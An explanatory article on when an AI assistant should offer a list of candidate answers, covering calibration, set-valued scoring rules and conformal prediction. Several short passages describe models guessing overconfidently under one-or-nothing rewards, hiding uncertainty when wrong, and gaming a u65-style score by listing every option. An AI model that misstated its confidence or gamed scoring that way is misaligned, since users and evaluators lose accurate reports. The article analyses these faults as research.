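# When an AI assistant should offer several candidate answers rather than commit to one

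## The possible responses to an uncertain question

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which generate text by assigning probabilities to what could come next. For many questions, the model gives substantial probability to more than one answer, and the assistant has several ways to respond. It may state only its best guess, which is quick to read but gives the reader no warning when the guess is wrong. It may also set out several candidates, which is safer but leaves the reader to choose. The best response for the reader depends on why there are several candidates, how likely each one is, and how serious a mistake would be.

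*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. A clinician might suspect acute appendicitis or a stone in the right kidney and not know which. If the patient types the symptoms into an assistant and asks what is wrong, the assistant can commit to one diagnosis, such as appendicitis. It can present a candidate set, naming appendicitis and a kidney stone as the plausible diagnoses, with or without a probability for each. It can answer less specifically, for instance that this looks like an acute abdominal problem that a doctor should examine today. That answer holds for either diagnosis and may be all the patient needs to act. The assistant can also ask whether the pain comes in waves, or whether there is blood in the urine. Or it can decline to diagnose, either by abstaining ("I can't tell from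 this") or by deferring, which means passing the decision to a person, here an emergency doctor.

An assistant can easily combine these responses. A sensible reply to this patient would probably name both conditions, say which is more likely and send the patient to a hospital anyway. Hedging is a way of committing to one answer, not a sixth response. "Probably appendicitis" tells the patient that the answer may be wrong but not what else the condition might be.

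### Why there are several candidates

A question can have more than one candidate answer because it is ambiguous, because the model lacks knowledge, or because several answers are correct.

A question is ambiguous when it has several reasonable readings with different answers. If a nurse asks "what's next for this patient?", the answer might be a blood test on one reading and a surgical consultation on another. Both answers can be right, and medical evidence can't show which reading the nurse meant. The nurse already knows, so the assistant can resolve the ambiguity by asking a short question or by listing the answers and labeling each with its reading.

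The diagnosis is a case of missing knowledge. If the patient has only one illness, appendicitis and a kidney stone are competing answers, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. The assistant needs more evidence, such as a further symptom, a test result or a search of the medical literature. Asking the patient "what did you mean?" would not provide it, but a question about the illness can still be the right response, because the patient may have some of that evidence. Until the evidence arrives, the assistant can list the competing diagnoses, give a broader answer that covers them all, or hand the case over.

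Some questions have several correct answers. Puri and colleagues give the example of a clinician who might order a complete blood count and a urinalysis to find out what a patient has, where both tests would be appropriate. Listing both gives a fuller answer, while saying "it might be a urinalysis" would wrongly imply doubt about whether that test is appropriate. Giving only one answer is often fine too, since a programmer who wants a working function seldom needs three.

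Statisticians usually distinguish instead between uncertainty that more information can remove and uncertainty that it can't. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with two questions that have the same possible answers: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give each option a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, which is epistemic (due to ignorance), but nothing available to the person would remove the uncertainty about the coin, which is aleatoric (due to chance).

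Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the distinction between chance and lack of knowledge may not matter to someone who has to answer immediately, since the odds can be fifty-fifty in both cases. It starts to matter when the decision can wait or some action would reduce the uncertainty, as when an assistant can ask, search or defer. If the question is how a coin will land, the honest reply is to list both outcomes, because no clarifying question would improve the answer. If the question is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", looking the word up is better than listing both meanings.

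They also admit that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is blurry, because cases that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is added. Some appendicitis patients and some kidney stone patients, for example, may be indistinguishable by symptoms alone, so even an ideal diagnostician could offer only probabilities. A urine test would remove part of that uncertainty. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what the assistant can find out. An assistant with a search tool and a patient willing to answer questions faces less irreducible uncertainty than one that must reply to a single message.

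### Where a confidence figure comes from

To choose among the responses, the assistant or its designers need to estimate how likely each candidate answer is to be correct. A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns, openly or by its behavior, to that answer being correct. There are three common ways to estimate it.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to read its output probabilities. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four numbered options and read the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "4" at the point where the answer was due. This works well with numbered options but is harder with free text, because the model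 divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "appendicitis" and "an inflamed appendix".

Sampling avoids this problem. Someone asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, then groups the replies by meaning and counts each group. Suppose ten runs on the patient's symptoms produce "acute appendicitis" three times, "appendicitis" twice, "an inflamed appendix" once, "kidney stone" twice, "a stone in the right ureter" once and "Crohn's disease" once. No exact wording appears more than three times, but grouping by meaning gives six replies for appendicitis, three for a urinary stone and one for Crohn's disease, so the estimated confidences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

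Grouping the answers takes judgment, because whether two belong together depends on what the answer is for. "Appendicitis" and "perforated appendicitis" name the same disease, but a surgeon would treat the second as far more urgent. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. The standard error on that 0.6 is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 10, or about 0.15, and a model that named appendicitis only half the time in the long run would still name it in six or more of ten samples 38% of the time. Agreement also measures only consistency, so a model that has absorbed a false belief from its training text may repeat it in all ten samples.

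The counts also don't show why the replies differ. The same split of six, three and one could come from an ambiguous question, from ignorance or from a question with many good answers, and distinguishing ambiguity from ignorance requires separate methods.

The remaining way is to ask the model for a probability in words or numbers. In a separate step, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and its earlier answer, and had it pick one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. These stated confidences separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. But when the researchers later allowed the models to abstain, the stated confidences helped predict which questions a model would skip, beyond what the token probabilities predicted.

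Kumaran and colleagues tested whether any of these numbers plays a part in what a model does, using one of their models, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its internal activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added that difference to its activity, or subtracted it, while the model answered new questions. Pushing toward high confidence made the model abstain less, and pushing toward low confidence made it abstain more. This is decent causal evidence, but it comes from multiple-choice questions and a single 2025 model.

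### Calibration and coverage

A confidence figure is only useful if it matches how often the model is right. This match is called calibration. When a model is well calibrated, about 60% of the answers to which it assigns 0.6 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, say ten, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

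Temperature scaling can partly correct poor calibration after training. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 for two answers convert to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing the scores by 2 first gives 0.73 and 0.27, which lowers the model's confidence in the first answer. Kumaran and colleagues chose the constant using 1,000 questions that they set aside for the purpose. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so it can't help a model whose confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help determine when to commit to one answer.

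Coverage is the counterpart, for a set of candidate answers, of calibration for a single answer. It is the share of questions for which the set contains an acceptable answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write the basic guarantee as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − δ, where X is the question, Y the true answer, C(X) the set offered and δ a small tolerated failure rate. With δ = 0.1, the set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time.

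This is marginal coverage, an average over all questions, so it can hide poor coverage on the hard ones. If four questions in five are easy and have 97.5% coverage, while the remaining fifth are hard and have 60%, the overall figure is still 90%. Conditional coverage requires 90% for (almost) every individual question. A patient with a puzzling illness would want conditional coverage, but it is much harder to provide. Listing every disease in the textbook would trivially achieve either kind, so a coverage figure means little without the size of the sets.

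If the candidates are rivals and their probabilities are calibrated, the chance that the set contains the truth is the sum of those probabilities. A set of appendicitis at 0.6 and a urinary stone at 0.3 should contain the truth nine times in ten. Adding is wrong when several candidates can be right at once. Puri and colleagues give a sample output for a feverish patient who is coughing blood, with tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. If these are rivals, they add up to 1.0, which means that one of them is certain to be correct and leaves no room for any other disease. If they are separate claims, any number of which may be true, and they are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.71.

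The word "coverage" has other uses. Puri and colleagues use it for the average share of correct answers within a set. In work on models that may decline to answer, it means the share of questions answered, which is better called the answer rate.

### Why chat models tend to give one answer

Assistants don't offer alternatives freely, largely because of how developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly refine it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the score is typically 1 if the model's answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.

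Suppose a model is trained with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose also that among patients with certain symptoms, 60% have appendicitis, 30% a urinary stone and 10% Crohn's disease. A model that gave the three diagnoses in those proportions would earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46 points per question on average, while a model that always answered "appendicitis" would earn 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model toward always giving the single most likely answer. The model also loses no points by guessing instead of saying "I don't know".

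This training can also inflate confidence estimates based on sampling. After enough of it, all ten samples may be appendicitis, which gives a confidence of 1.0 for a diagnosis that is right 60% of the time. Puri and colleagues, who cite several reports of this loss of variety, trained a small model (Qwen3-8B) on medical cases with the one-or-nothing score, then drew three separate answers per patient. The answers scored 0.62 for diversity, where 1.0 means that all three always differed. Their main comparison doesn't include an untrained model sampled in the same way, so the figure shows how much the trained model repeats itself but not how much of the repetition is due to the training.

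The same trained model could still produce alternatives. When Puri and colleagues asked it for three diagnoses in one reply, it gave three different ones almost every time, and the share that were correct rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.67. But for a variant also trained to report its confidence, asking for a list lowered that share from 0.65 to 0.49. Prompting for a list is evidently not a reliable solution, and Puri and colleagues propose rewarding whole sets of answers during training.

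The wording of an answer also matters, because a model can be divided between answers and still write as if it were certain. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argued that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers should hedge whichever one it gives. They proposed measuring the gap between a model's internal confidence and the decisiveness of its prose. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that chat models, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude, tended not to express uncertainty even when they were making errors. Those models are long out of date, but developers still address this concern when they write about how their models should behave.

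### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a constitution for its models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution asks Claude to be "calibrated", which includes not conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, so Claude should neither bluff nor hedge needlessly. Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but the constitution lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the behaviors that make the model annoying and less useful. In one of its examples, a person who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several, so supplying only one could be reading the request too literally.

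Anthropic also uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague or noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy or to placate people. A related fault is giving a list or broad answer that reveals less than the model knows so that nobody can mark it wrong. That motive doesn't quite fit the definition of cowardice, but such an answer still violates the requirement that the model be calibrated.

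OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe as a document "outlining intended model behavior". The October 2025 version tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to look for the missing information in context or outside sources before asking the user (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant should make an attempt and mention what would improve it, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

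In the examples that accompany the rule, an assistant asked for popular colleges in Rochester should assume the user means Rochester, New York, and add that they may have meant another one. Stopping to ask counts as a violation. If asked for the roster of "the giants", the assistant should ask which team the user means, since there are baseball Giants in San Francisco and Japan and football Giants in New York. It can answer without asking if it already knows that the user follows San Francisco. With a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the assistant should ask for the name of the drug, and both a guess ("it looks like ibuprofen") and a flat "I can't answer that" are violations. When asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, it may answer "over 100" or "100-150", but not "127". This implies that the assistant should be less specific when it is unsure of the exact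 figure.

OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 text, the assistant should by default express doubt in ordinary language and give percentages only when asked, so the patient would read "most likely appendicitis, possibly a kidney stone" and not "0.6 and 0.3". OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The order is reasonable, but it doesn't cover a reply that names both the right diagnosis and a wrong one. It also doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, which we would need to know to work out how likely an answer must be before giving it is better than not answering.

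## How to calculate whether a list beats a single answer

Once each outcome has a value in points, choosing whether to commit, list or abstain becomes a short calculation.

Suppose that the candidates are rivals, so that exactly one of them is correct, and that the assistant has a calibrated probability for each. A single correct answer earns 1 point. A candidate set of size s that contains the correct answer earns g(s) points, where g(1) is 1 and g falls as the set grows, because a longer list leaves the reader with more to sort out. A set without the correct answer costs c points, and abstaining earns 0. If P is the probability that the set contains the correct answer, its expected payoff is

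P × g(s) − (1 − P) × c

To find the best set, the assistant only has to compare its most probable answer, its two most probable, its three most probable, and so on. With twenty candidates, that means comparing 20 sets instead of more than a million. Every pair earns g(2) if it contains the truth and loses c if it doesn't, so the best pair is the one most likely to contain the truth, which is the two most probable answers. The same is true for sets of any other size. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) proves this for the case where c is 0, and the same reasoning works for any c.

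### Answering or abstaining

Suppose the assistant can give only one answer or none, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses c points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × c points on average, which is more than 0 when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied when a character-reading machine should reject an input. The assistant should answer when its confidence is above 0.5 if c = 1, above 0.75 if c = 3, and above 0.9 if c = 9.

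Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and no answer earns 0. If a patient's symptoms suggest appendicitis with probability 0.6, giving that diagnosis beats giving no answer only when c is below 1.5. Training commonly sets c to 0, so any answer with some chance of being right beats no answer. Some benchmarks now subtract points for errors to discourage guessing.

By the same algebra, a list of s answers beats abstaining when P, its chance of containing the truth, is greater than c/(g(s) + c). Since g(s) is less than 1 for a list, this chance must be higher than the chance a single answer needs of being right. It usually is higher, but whether it is high enough depends on g.

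### How much a correct pair is worth

An obvious choice for g(s) is 1/s, which researchers call discounted accuracy. A correct pair then earns half a point and a correct set of three earns a third. If wrong answers score zero, a list never has a higher expected score than the most probable single answer. The expected score of a set is P/s, the average probability of its candidates, and an average can't be higher than its largest member. For the patient, "appendicitis" has an expected score of 0.60, and "appendicitis or a urinary stone" has 0.45. Mortier and colleagues give the example of ten answers with a probability of 0.1 each, where naming all ten has an expected score of 0.1, the same as picking one at random.

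*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) uses two doctors to show what discounted accuracy misses. In the simplest version, there are two possible diseases. One doctor always says "either", while the other always names one at random. That measure gives the first doctor half a point every time and the second 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both average half a point. Yet most people would prefer the first doctor, who, in the paper's words, "delivers what he promises".

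They attribute the difference between the two doctors to variability. Someone who prefers a sure half point to a coin toss between 1 and 0 should value a pair containing the correct diagnosis at more than 0.5, while someone who doesn't care about variability has no reason to prefer the first doctor. This conclusion depends on a wrong diagnosis scoring 0. If a wrong diagnosis does harm and scores −c instead, the second doctor's average falls to 0.5 − 0.5c, and the first doctor is better even for someone who doesn't care about variability.

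Aversion to variability also matters less when only the combined result of many answers matters. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who makes many trades a day and cares about the total. Over enough trades, good and bad guesses average out, and the advantage of the cautious answer shrinks toward zero. Someone with one medical question therefore has more reason to want a list than a company that runs thousands of queries and looks only at the overall result.

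Zaffalon and colleagues considered 0.6 to 0.8 reasonable for a correct pair and used 0.65 in their experiments. Two formulas have since become common. The u65 score sets g(s) to 1.6/s − 0.6/s², which gives a correct pair 0.65. The u80 score uses 2.2/s − 1.2/s², which gives a correct pair 0.80. With no penalty for errors, a pair has a higher expected score than a single answer under u65 when the second candidate is more than 54% as likely as the first, and under u80 when it is more than 25% as likely. For the patient, committing to appendicitis has a slightly higher expected score under u65 (0.600 to 0.585), while naming both conditions has a higher one under u80 (0.72 to 0.60).

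A small change in the value of a correct pair can reverse a comparison. On a dataset with two classes, Zaffalon and colleagues compared a program that always gives one class with a program that gives both in uncertain cases. The second program scored slightly higher with a correct pair worth 0.65, but would have scored slightly lower with the pair worth 0.60.

The scores are easier to judge when converted to penalties. For the choice between one answer and two, giving a correct pair 0.65 points is equivalent to giving it 0.5 and deducting 0.43 points for every error. Giving it 0.80 is equivalent to giving it 0.5 and deducting 1.5 points for every error. A designer who has no opinion about the value of a pair may still have one about whether a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

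### A worked example

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, describe a student, Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. Suppose someone asks an assistant where Latif will go, and a correct answer that names s schools scores g(s) = log(4/s)/log 4. This score measures how much the answer narrows down the four options, as a share of how much naming only the right school would. One school earns 1 point, two earn 0.5, three earn 0.21, and all four earn 0, because the person asking already knew Latif would choose one of them. Researchers have used similar scores for dates and places.

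The expected payoffs for four values of c are:

| Response | Chance of containing the truth | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.07 | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.30 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| All four | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When errors carry no penalty (c = 0), the assistant should say "Yale", and this remains the best answer until c reaches 0.13. It should name two schools when c is between 0.13 and 0.79, and three when c is between 0.79 and 1.52. Above 1.52, it should either abstain or name all four, which score the same.

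Under Chow's rule alone, the assistant would answer "Yale" until c reached 0.61 and abstain after that. Between 0.61 and 1.52, a list has a positive payoff, so it beats abstaining. But the payoffs in this range are small. At c = 1 the best list has a payoff of 0.06 and the next best 0.02, so slightly different probabilities could change which list is best.

Lists do worse when one answer is much more likely than the others. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 and the penalty for an error, c, is 1 point, the expected score is 0.60 for the single answer, 0.43 for the pair and 0.20 for the set of three. The pair scores higher than the single answer only when c is above 2.17.

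These results are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. Suppose a model reports 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 for Latif when the true figures are 0.38, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12. With c at 1, it will commit to Yale with an expected score of 0.60 based on its reported probabilities, but its true average will be −0.24. Mortier and colleagues analyzed how the total error in the probabilities sets an upper limit on this kind of loss.

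When the probabilities themselves are in doubt, another way to decide is to check whether the same answer wins under different starting assumptions. Corani and Antonucci (*Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, 2012) ran the same calculation from many starting assumptions and gave a single answer only if it came out ahead under all of them. Otherwise, their program dropped any answer that some other answer beat under every assumption, and listed the rest. Ordinary classifiers, which always give one answer, were less accurate than usual on the cases where the program gave a list.

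In the Latif example, the u65 score gives 0.36 for naming all four schools, although that tells the person asking nothing new. If the penalty c is above about 0.40, naming all four is even the best response under this score. A model trained on this score with such a penalty could earn points on hard multiple-choice questions by evasively repeating the options.

The logarithmic score avoids this, but only because the number of options is known. Most questions to an assistant have no fixed list of possible answers. Suppose a patient's symptoms could indicate any of 1,000 diseases, so that a correct list of s answers scores log(1000/s)/log 1000. A correct pair is then worth 0.90, compared with 0.50 if there were only four possible diseases. For the patient with appendicitis at 0.6 and a urinary stone at 0.3, the pair scores 0.81 with 1,000 diseases and beats the single answer even when wrong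 answers carry no penalty. With four diseases it scores 0.45 and loses. It is odd that the advice changes, because the probabilities of the two diagnoses are the same in both cases.

### Guessing as a trade between accuracy and informativeness

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in explaining ordinary guesses. Dorst and Mandelkern start with some puzzling judgments about Latif. "Yale" is a natural guess, even though "not Yale", which sounds strange, is more likely to be right. "Yale or Harvard" sounds fine with a 68% chance of being right, but "Yale, Stanford or NYU" sounds odd with a 70% chance. If people only wanted to be right, they would prefer the more probable guess in each pair.

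Dorst and Mandelkern explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure informativeness by the share of possible answers that a guess rules out. "Yale" rules out three quarters of the four schools, and "Yale or Harvard" rules out half. A false guess is worth 0, and a true guess is worth J raised to the power of that share, where J is at least 1 and measures how much the guesser values informativeness. For Latif, the best guess is all four schools when J is below 1.67, three schools up to 2.80, two up to 10.25, and Yale alone above that. Depending on J, a guesser can defend naming any number of schools, but can never defend including a school while leaving out a more probable one. This agrees with the result that the best set of each size holds the most probable answers.

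J does not depend on the practical stakes. Dorst and Mandelkern distinguish a person's private guess from the guess they say aloud. Someone threatened with a punch for any mistake has good reason to keep quiet, but their private guess may stay the same. An assistant gives its reply to someone who may act on it, so its calculation also needs a penalty for errors.

Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts the general idea but objects to the formula, partly because of how it treats questions whose answers are all equally likely. At J = 4, Dorst and Mandelkern's formula gives "heads" and "heads or tails" the same score for a fair coin, but for a fair die it gives the highest score to guesses that name exactly four of the six numbers. Skipper sees no reason to favor four, and thinks a risk-neutral guesser should find all these guesses equally good.

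Skipper's other objection is more important for assistants. Suppose that Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning a golf tournament, Phil Mickelson has 1%, and the other players share the remaining 1%. If the other players count as one option, "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson" for almost any J. But if each of them counts as a separate option, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes the better guess once the field is large enough, which at J = 5 means 159 players. Woods and Mickelson are no more likely to win than before, so Skipper argues that the comparison between the two guesses shouldn't change. An assistant would face the same problem if its decision to mention a second diagnosis depended on how finely a textbook divides up the rare diseases.

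Skipper replaces the share of answers ruled out with the logarithm of the ratio of possible answers to answers named. Which of two guesses is better then depends only on their probabilities and sizes. At J = e (about 2.72), the value of a true guess is proportional to 1/s, where s is the number of answers named, as in discounted accuracy. Skipper's neutral point is therefore the same one that Zaffalon and colleagues derived from bets.

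As a result, for some sets of probabilities, certain list sizes can never be best. If the horses in a race have chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, no value of J makes it best to name two of them, but if the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, a J between 1.73 and 1.97 does. Skipper defends this result by arguing that it is odd to name the second horse and not the third when they are almost equally likely. Skipper doesn't claim that the case against Dorst and Mandelkern is decisive. If Woods has a 50% chance, Mickelson has 40%, and a hundred amateurs share the rest, some people will feel that the two favorites stand out and belong together.

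Skipper's principle also has a drawback, because a score that ignores how many answers were possible can't give 0 for naming all of them. For multiple-choice questions, where the options are known and repeating them is useless, a score like log(4/s)/log 4 is better. For open questions, a score that depends only on the length of the list makes more sense.

Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, avoid this dispute by not looking for a single best guess. They rule out a guess only if another is at least as probable and at least as specific, and better on one of the two. Economists call the remaining options a Pareto front. For Latif, these are the top school, the top two, the top three and all four. In the race with chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, naming one, two or three horses is permissible.

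This account needs fewer assumptions and is the part that all of these authors can agree on (ties aside). But an assistant has to send one reply, and Linnemann and Azhar say that choosing among the permissible guesses requires some outside value, such as profit or a person's happiness. They leave open what that value should be. For an assistant, g and c can supply it.

Experiments with people support the trade-off account fairly well. In *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025), participants saw a box of colored balls and guessed the color of a ball drawn at random, naming as many of the four colors as they liked. When there were three balls of each color, almost everyone named all four colors. When one color had nine balls and the others one each, most people named only that color. With six, three, two and one, about half named one color and half named two. Dorst and Mandelkern's account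 fitted these results well. But it predicted that most people would name two colors for a box with five, three, three and one, and they mostly named one or three.

*Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) explains this by treating a guess as a compressed summary of all the probabilities. A listener who hears "red or blue" will assume that red and blue are about equally likely and that both are more likely than the other colors, which is misleading if there are as many yellow balls as blue. On this view, even naming all four colors conveys some information, since it suggests that no color stands out. An assistant that names two diagnoses and omits a third that is nearly as likely as the second may mislead the reader in the same way, even if the pair has the highest expected payoff. Giving a probability for each candidate would help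 prevent this.

### What a list costs the reader

We can also derive g from the work that a list creates for the reader. Suppose the reader has to check every candidate, and each check after the first subtracts k points. A correct list is then worth 1 − k(s − 1), and the checks subtract the same k(s − 1) points if the list is wrong. Adding a candidate with probability q gains q × (1 + c) points on average and loses k, so the assistant should list every candidate whose probability is above k/(1 + c).

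If the patient loses 0.15 points for each extra check (k = 0.15) and c is 0, the assistant should mention appendicitis (probability 0.6) and a urinary stone (0.3) but leave out Crohn's disease (0.1). If c is 1, the threshold falls to 0.075 and the assistant should list Crohn's disease too. For a programmer who can try each suggested fix in a few seconds, k is close to zero, so the list can be long. Easy checking may also lower c, because a reader who tests an answer before relying on it can catch mistakes early.

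The threshold is lower still if the reader can check the candidates in order and stop at the right one, because the reader checks an extra candidate only when all the earlier ones have failed. For this patient, appendicitis or a stone will be the answer nine times in ten, so adding Crohn's disease subtracts only 0.015 points on average and is worthwhile even when c is 0.

When some mistakes are worse than others, the best list may leave out a more probable answer to make room for a less probable one. Suppose we replace Crohn's disease, the third diagnosis, with a condition that has the same probability of 0.1 but is often fatal if missed. Leaving it out when it is the correct diagnosis loses 10 points, compared with 1 point for each of the others. For a list of two, with g(2) at 0.5, each candidate adds its probability times the sum of 0.5 and the penalty for missing it. That is 1.05 for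 the dangerous condition, 0.90 for appendicitis and 0.45 for the stone. The assistant should therefore name the dangerous condition and appendicitis, even though the stone is three times as likely as the dangerous condition.

A wrong answer can also be partly useful. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, describe a drone that checks farms for leaf diseases and calls in an expert when it detects a possible case. If each expert covers all the diseases of one type of plant, a wrong diagnosis may still bring the right expert. They propose scoring sets of answers in a way that gives credit for such near misses and still lets a computer find the best set quickly.

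### Finding out what a user wants

The value of a correct pair differs from person to person, and few users could put a number on it. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) proposes a way to work it out from simple comparisons. The method uses the family of scores that includes u65 and u80, in which one number sets the value of a correct pair between 0.5 and 1. The user sees a few examples with their correct answers and the predictions of two programs, one of which gives lists more often, and says which program is better.

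The procedure picks examples so that the two programs would tie if the user's value for a correct pair were in the middle of the remaining range. That middle value is 0.75 at the start, so the user could compare a program that gives a correct single answer 80% of the time with one that gives a correct single answer 65% of the time and a correct pair another 20% of the time, since 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80. If the user prefers the second program, a correct pair must be worth more than 0.75 to them. Each choice cuts the range roughly in half.

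Lopes de Souza and colleagues tested this on six datasets, including wine quality, heart disease and images of clothing. No comparison needed more than 12 examples, and five rounds took between 32 and 42 examples in total. That would be too many for someone asking a chatbot one question, but reasonable for a hospital setting up a diagnostic tool. The tests used a simulated user who always chose according to a fixed value, equivalent to 0.60 for a correct pair. Real people may be less consistent, and the researchers say the obvious next step is an experiment with them.

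They also question whether every wrong set should score the same. A user may prefer a wrong list to a wrong single answer, because the list at least signals that the prediction is unreliable. If so, c should be lower for lists than for single answers, and the assistant should list more often than the calculations above suggest.

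## Conformal language modeling: candidate sets with a statistical guarantee

An overconfident model will leave the right answer off its lists more often than its probabilities predict. To deal with this, designers can use a statistical method called conformal prediction. They first test the model on questions with known answers to see how well the right answers score. They then make the candidate sets long enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, though the sets then have to be longer.

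### Conformal prediction with a fixed list of answers

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, is for questions with a fixed list of possible answers. The designer needs a calibration set of questions with known answers that were not used to train the model. For each question, the designer scores how badly the known answer fits the model's output. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the known answer, so an answer with a probability of 0.7 scores 0.3.

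Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses and wants coverage of 90%. It sorts their scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its threshold. If the 90th score is 0.75, the assistant lists every disease that scores 0.75 or less for a new patient, meaning a probability of at least 0.25. For the patient with appendicitis at 0.6, a urinary stone at 0.3 and Crohn's disease at 0.1, it lists appendicitis and a urinary stone.

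With n calibration questions and a tolerated failure rate of ε, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With eight past patients and ε = 0.1, the rank is nine, but there are only eight scores, so the assistant has to list every disease.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) states the guarantee that the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Questions drawn at random from the same source meet this condition. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 lowest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets are longer because a poor model gives low probabilities to right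 answers, which raises the threshold.

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over easy and hard questions and over the calibration sets the hospital might have collected. With 99 patients in the calibration set, the hospital's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across those possible sets.

A coverage target also doesn't account for how useful the list is. In the Latif law school example, the three most likely schools have a combined chance of 88%, so if every question looked like this one, the assistant would have to name all four to meet a 90% target.

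### Why free text needs a different method

An open question has no fixed list of answers to score. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^47 different ten-token answers, too many for any computer to score. Many of them also mean the same thing. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways around this. Some researchers restrict the method to tasks such as multiple choice. Others sample answers repeatedly and assume that the right one is among them, an assumption the paper calls unrealistic.

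Quach and colleagues also sample answers, but they calibrate the sampling process itself, including when to stop. They count a set as successful if it contains at least one acceptable answer, rather than requiring one particular string of words. An answer is acceptable if it passes a separate test, which they call an admission function. This test can be a doctor's judgment or a program that compares the answer with a reference written by a person.

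### Building the set one sample at a time

The algorithm draws one answer at a time from the model and discards it if its quality is below a first threshold. In the experiments, quality was the probability that the model gave to the whole answer, adjusted for length. The algorithm also discards an answer if its words overlap too much with those of an answer already in the set. It adds the remaining answers to the set.

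The algorithm then computes a confidence score for the whole set. If the score reaches a third threshold, the algorithm stops and returns the set. Otherwise it draws another answer, up to a fixed maximum.

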